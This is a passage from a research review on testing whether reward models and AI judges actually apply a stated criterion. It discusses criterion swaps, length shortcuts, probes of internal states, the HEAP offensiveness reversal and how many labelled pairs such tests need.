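| The model uses a shortcut | Test only on pairs of similar length from the same source | Accuracy moves towards 50%, from above or below |
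| The model applies a stated criterion | Swap or delete the criterion text | The ranking changes with the text |

Another test is to train a small probe on the frozen model and check whether the model represents the held-out criterion at all. The result mainly helps researchers decide what to do next, because better instructions can't bring out a judgement the model doesn't contain.

### Checking the labels and the pairs

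Suppose a model ranks 80% of pairs correctly by helpfulness, and helpfulness agrees with brevity on 60% of them. If the model learned only helpfulness, it should score about 80% on brevity where the two labels agree and about 20% where they conflict, or 56% overall. Many other models could score 56%, but few would show this split, so the split is much better evidence than the overall score.

Some existing datasets would support this test, including *Multi-Crit*, which records a preferred answer for each criterion on the same pair, and the CHASM scores that Ashida and Komachi released.

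Relabelling can distinguish a real conflict between criteria from a reversed scale. Raters who follow the training protocol judge a sample of the held-out pairs again, and the researcher scores the same model against the new labels. Labelling pairs on both criteria isn't enough, because reversed labels also make the criteria look opposed. The share of labels that change also limits how much annotation could explain. If the new raters change only 10% of the labels, accuracy can't move by more than 10 points, so a bigger failure must have another cause. The hate-speech experiment by Kern and colleagues came close to this test, but it varied only the layout of the questions.

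Matching pairs on length removes the length shortcut, but it can also remove real differences in quality. Researchers should therefore test the training criterion on matched pairs too. If accuracy stays high on that criterion but falls to 50% on the held-out one, the model learned something besides length, but only length transferred. An easier version keeps every pair and compares accuracy when the longer output won with accuracy when the shorter one won. A rule that always picks the longer output would score 100% in the first case and 0% in the second.

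### Changing the criterion and keeping the answers

One kind of test keeps two answers fixed and changes the stated criterion. A model that has learned a single ranking, whether from a related criterion or from a shortcut, should keep the answers in the same order. Pitis and colleagues wrote one such test, using pairs with opposing criteria, and ordinary reward models did well on it.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports a much worse result for a chatbot that graded single answers as pass or fail. The test used 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. A language model reversed the criteria, while the conversations and answers stayed the same. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases when the answers came from the chatbot Gemma and 32.2% when they came from LLaMA.

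Those figures probably understate the judge's sensitivity to the criterion, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its reverse. If the criterion is to name the correct dose and the reverse is to name an incorrect one, an answer that names no dose should fail both. The judge also often missed changes in the answer. When Bagaria and colleagues kept the criterion and replaced an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of 493 cases. For LLaMA's answers, then, reversing the criterion had almost as much effect as reversing the answer. The judge may have been poor at judging in general, rather than at reading the criterion in particular.

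Other judges have a similar weakness. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) made small edits to texts and had human annotators establish which edits affected the quality being judged. Seven judges scored 0.945 for keeping their verdict when an edit didn't matter, but only 0.319 for changing it when one did. A swap test should therefore include cases where the correct answer changes. Otherwise, it can't distinguish a judge that ignores the criterion from one that rarely changes its verdict for any reason.

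The test also needs a paraphrase as a control, since rewording alone can affect a judge. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reordered and reworded scoring rubrics without changing their meaning, and found larger shifts in methods that rely directly on the rubric's wording. *Judging in Latent Space* (2026) uses this control to test a reward model that reasons in compressed internal states instead of written words. It compares the original rubric with a paraphrase and with a version that changes one criterion to favour a particular response. The changed criterion shifted the model's preference in the intended direction. The experiment then restored the original rubric but replayed the internal reasoning the model had produced under the changed one, and the shift carried over. So the criterion affected the model's reasoning as well as its initial processing of the prompt.

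Deleting the criterion is easier than reversing it, but the result is harder to interpret. If accuracy barely changes, the model may have ignored the criterion, or the criterion may have been redundant, as it probably was for many of the code pairs in *Themis*. A reference answer can also make a criterion redundant. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) has a useful design for testing this. Six judges regrade the same answers to 12 questions, first without the detailed criteria and then without the official answer either.

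### When one example changes the criterion

A model can also learn of a new criterion from labelled examples. *Criterion-Conditional In-Context Learning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models that read both images and text. The models had to decide whether a product, a medical scan or a surveillance video was abnormal, using either a strict criterion under which any defect counted or a lenient one under which only serious defects did.

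Each prompt had three labelled examples: one clearly normal, one clearly abnormal and one borderline. Only the label of the borderline example changed with the criterion. Yang and colleagues then measured two things:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of borderline test cases that the model gets right under both criteria. A model that gives the same answer both times scores 0%, and one that tosses a coin each time scores 25%.
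- **Invariance** is the share of clear cases that it gets right under both.

Most sensitivity scores were below 20%, which is worse than tossing coins. On industrial products, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an invariance of 89.0% and a sensitivity of 20.0%. Most of the models seem to have applied the same standard of what counts as abnormal throughout. Stronger models have since come out, so these scores may understate what the best ones can do.

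Describing the criterion in words instead of showing labelled images made the models more reliable on clear cases but no more sensitive to the change, and sometimes less sensitive. This is evidence against the view that a capable model only needs to be told the criterion.

Training helped a great deal. Yang and colleagues showed the models the same test image twice, but changed the borderline example's label the second time, which also changed the correct answer. The table gives the sensitivity of Qwen2.5-VL-7B after training on each subject.

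| Trained on | Products (%) | Medical scans (%) | Surveillance video (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 13.8 | 8.5 | 0.0 |
| Products | 68.3 | 57.1 | 14.8 |
| Medical scans | 64.7 | 83.1 | 3.3 |
| Surveillance video | 46.1 | 49.4 | 45.7 |

Much of the skill transferred between products and scans, but little transferred to video. The models also handled a third, intermediate criterion that was absent from training. After training on products, Qwen's sensitivity on products was 55.6% with three criteria, which is a harder test because an answer has to be right under all three.

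This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to use a criterion and not just learn the criterion. But all the criteria were stricter or more lenient versions of the same one. Moving a threshold is a smaller change than switching from informativeness to offensiveness, which may also change the order of the outputs.

### Looking for the criterion inside the model

If a probe can predict the held-out labels from the frozen model's internal state, the model contains relevant information that its score may not use. If a good probe fails, instructions probably won't help, and the model needs further training. The probe learns from labels for the held-out criterion, so its success doesn't count as transfer.

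In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built MRMBench, a benchmark of such probes for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each criterion, they froze a reward model and trained a linear classifier on its internal state at the end of a response. In the easier version, the classifier chooses between two labels, such as harmful and harmless. The table compares two reward models with general-purpose models from the same families.

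| Model | Harmlessness (%) | Helpfulness (%) | Correctness (%) | Complexity (%) | Verbosity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 68.7 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 88.4 | 74.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 89.1 | 79.1 |
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B (reward model) | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 91.1 | 82.2 |

Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences but have trouble capturing several criteria at once. RM-Gemma-2B looks like a clear example, because harmlessness is harder to read from its internal state than from Gemma's, while the other criteria are easier to read.

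However, other reward models got several of the same scores as RM-Gemma-2B: four also scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, two scored 82.2% on verbosity, and one scored 74.5% on correctness. These probes probably gave every response the most common label. If so, the scores are almost no evidence of what RM-Gemma-2B represents. The probes were also trained for only about 100 steps at a low learning rate, so they may have missed information that was there. The LLaMA-based model's 90.9% on harmlessness is more convincing, because it is far above most other models' scores.

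Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran a better-controlled test in *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*. Two chatbots with about 27 billion parameters, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, rated 1,600 news summaries from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The chatbots' fluency scores disagreed with human experts' scores, with a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.42 for Gemma and −0.11 for Qwen. Probes trained to predict the experts' ratings from the internal states that produced those scores reached 0.56 and 0.60. Simple text statistics, which might reveal a shortcut based on length, reached at most 0.14.

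Alpha penalises differences in overall level as well as in ranking, so the negative figures don't show that the judges ranked the summaries backwards. If experts rate three summaries 5, 5 and 4 and a judge rates them 3, 3 and 2, the order is identical but alpha is about −0.36. The judges were instructed to penalise capitalisation errors, and all the summaries were in lower case, so the judges may simply have been too harsh. Haldar and colleagues partly checked this by refitting the judges' scores to the experts' ratings. That improved the scores, but the probes on the internal states still did better. The probes didn't always beat the original scores, though. On consistency, Gemma's own scores reached 0.64 and the probe 0.56.

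The study also provides evidence on whether AI judges confuse one criterion with another. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of AI judges, cites findings that the judges often mix up fluency and relevance and follow their own reading of a criterion over the instructions. Haldar and colleagues looked for internal features that were more active on good summaries or on bad ones. When they repeated the search for the same criterion on different summaries, the two sets of features overlapped by 0.86 in Gemma and 0.83 in Qwen. For different criteria, the overlap was 0.62 in Gemma and 0.40 in Qwen. They conclude that the judges distinguish between criteria.

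That conclusion is slightly too strong, because each set of features was chosen using the experts' ratings for one criterion. The experts rated coherence and consistency differently, so the sets would differ even if the stated criterion had no effect on the judge. A better test would train two probes to predict the experts' coherence ratings, one from the judge's internal states while it scores coherence and the other from its internal states while it scores consistency. If the stated criterion affects the judge, the first probe should predict the ratings more accurately.

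### The offensiveness reversal in HEAP

Random label errors cannot explain why BART's cross-task accuracy on the offensiveness of replies to hate speech is as low as 28.50%. The remaining possible explanations are that offensiveness really conflicts with the training criteria, that its scale runs in the opposite direction from theirs, or that the model uses a shortcut that favors the wrong answer on this criterion.

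HEAP seems to mark the more offensive reply as better, although neither Mehri and Shwartz nor Ashida and Komachi state which reply it marks. The model is instructed to determine "how offensive the counter narrative is", which fits a higher score for a more offensive reply. Also, when BART was trained directly on these labels, its scores had a correlation of +0.440 with the original human ratings, which are higher for more offensive replies. If BART had learned to favour inoffensive replies, the correlation should have been negative, unless Mehri and Shwartz reversed the ratings before calculating it.

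If the more offensive reply is the "good" one, the cross-task model preferred the less offensive reply in 71.5% of pairs. That preference would be unsurprising in a model trained on the suitability and informativeness of replies to hate speech. The result would also mean that BART didn't follow its instruction, since a model that scored replies by offensiveness would have ranked most pairs correctly.

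This reading fits less well with the nearly 24,000 training pairs on the offensiveness of the hateful posts themselves. The correlation for that task was also positive (+0.425), so the more offensive post was probably the winner there too. A model that applied the same pattern to the replies would have scored above 50%. BART may not have transferred the pattern, since its input was a post alone in one task and a post with a reply in the other.

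A reversed scale would also leave open what BART had learned. CHASM has one reply to each post from each of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-3. GPT-3's replies were much longer, and more of them were both inoffensive and opposed to the post, so a model that preferred long replies could appear to prefer inoffensive ones. HEAP's counts suggest that it pairs replies to the same post. If so, every pair compares two systems, and the source can't be matched. The best substitute is to use only pairs of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo replies, since both are short.

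The released scores would settle most of this. Comparing about a dozen HEAP labels with the original ratings would show which way the scale runs. Some labels may be wrong whichever way it runs, because a rating of 0 means "not sure" and a simple conversion would treat it as less offensive than 1. Correlating offensiveness with the other two criteria would show whether it really conflicts with them. Asking BART for the least offensive reply would test whether the instruction has any effect. Until someone runs these checks, a reversed scale remains a hypothesis, though the most likely one.

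### How many labelled pairs a test needs

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model with a true accuracy of p is better or worse than guessing. The usual standard is a test at the 5% significance level with 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference four times out of five. The number of independent pairs needed is approximately

n = [(0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

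This gives 194 pairs for a true accuracy of 60%, 47 for 70% or 30%, and about 780 for 55%. A reversal as strong as 30% therefore takes far fewer pairs to detect than weak transfer does. With HEAP's 68 test pairs for offensiveness, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would pass the test only about 38% of the time.

HEAP could have used much larger test sets without collecting more data. Cross-task training doesn't use the held-out criterion's training pairs, so those pairs could also have been used for testing. For offensiveness, this would have added 548 pairs, enough to detect an accuracy of about 56%. Some of the replies would already have appeared in training under other criteria, but that is also true of the existing test pairs.

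A small labelled sample can show whether a model's scores should be reversed. If the model's true accuracy is 28.5%, 21 labelled pairs identify the right direction about 98% of the time. If it is 40%, the same number of pairs does so only 83% of the time. Whether reversal keeps working on other data depends on why the scores were wrong. If the scale was backwards, reversing the scores fully corrects it. If the model had learned to score longer outputs higher, reversal makes it score shorter ones higher, which will fail on data where longer outputs are better.

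A sample of that size can also be used to correct scores that are too harsh or too generous, as the fluency scores may have been. But raising or stretching all the scores doesn't change their order, so it can't improve pair accuracy. Improving a model whose pair accuracy is 50% requires new information about the criterion, which 1,280 labelled examples provided for the news summary probes.

A few labelled examples in the prompt may be enough for some models. When Yang and colleagues increased the examples from three to as many as nine, GPT-4o's sensitivity on industrial products rose from 29.7% to 59.3%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rose only from 13.8% to 18.1%.
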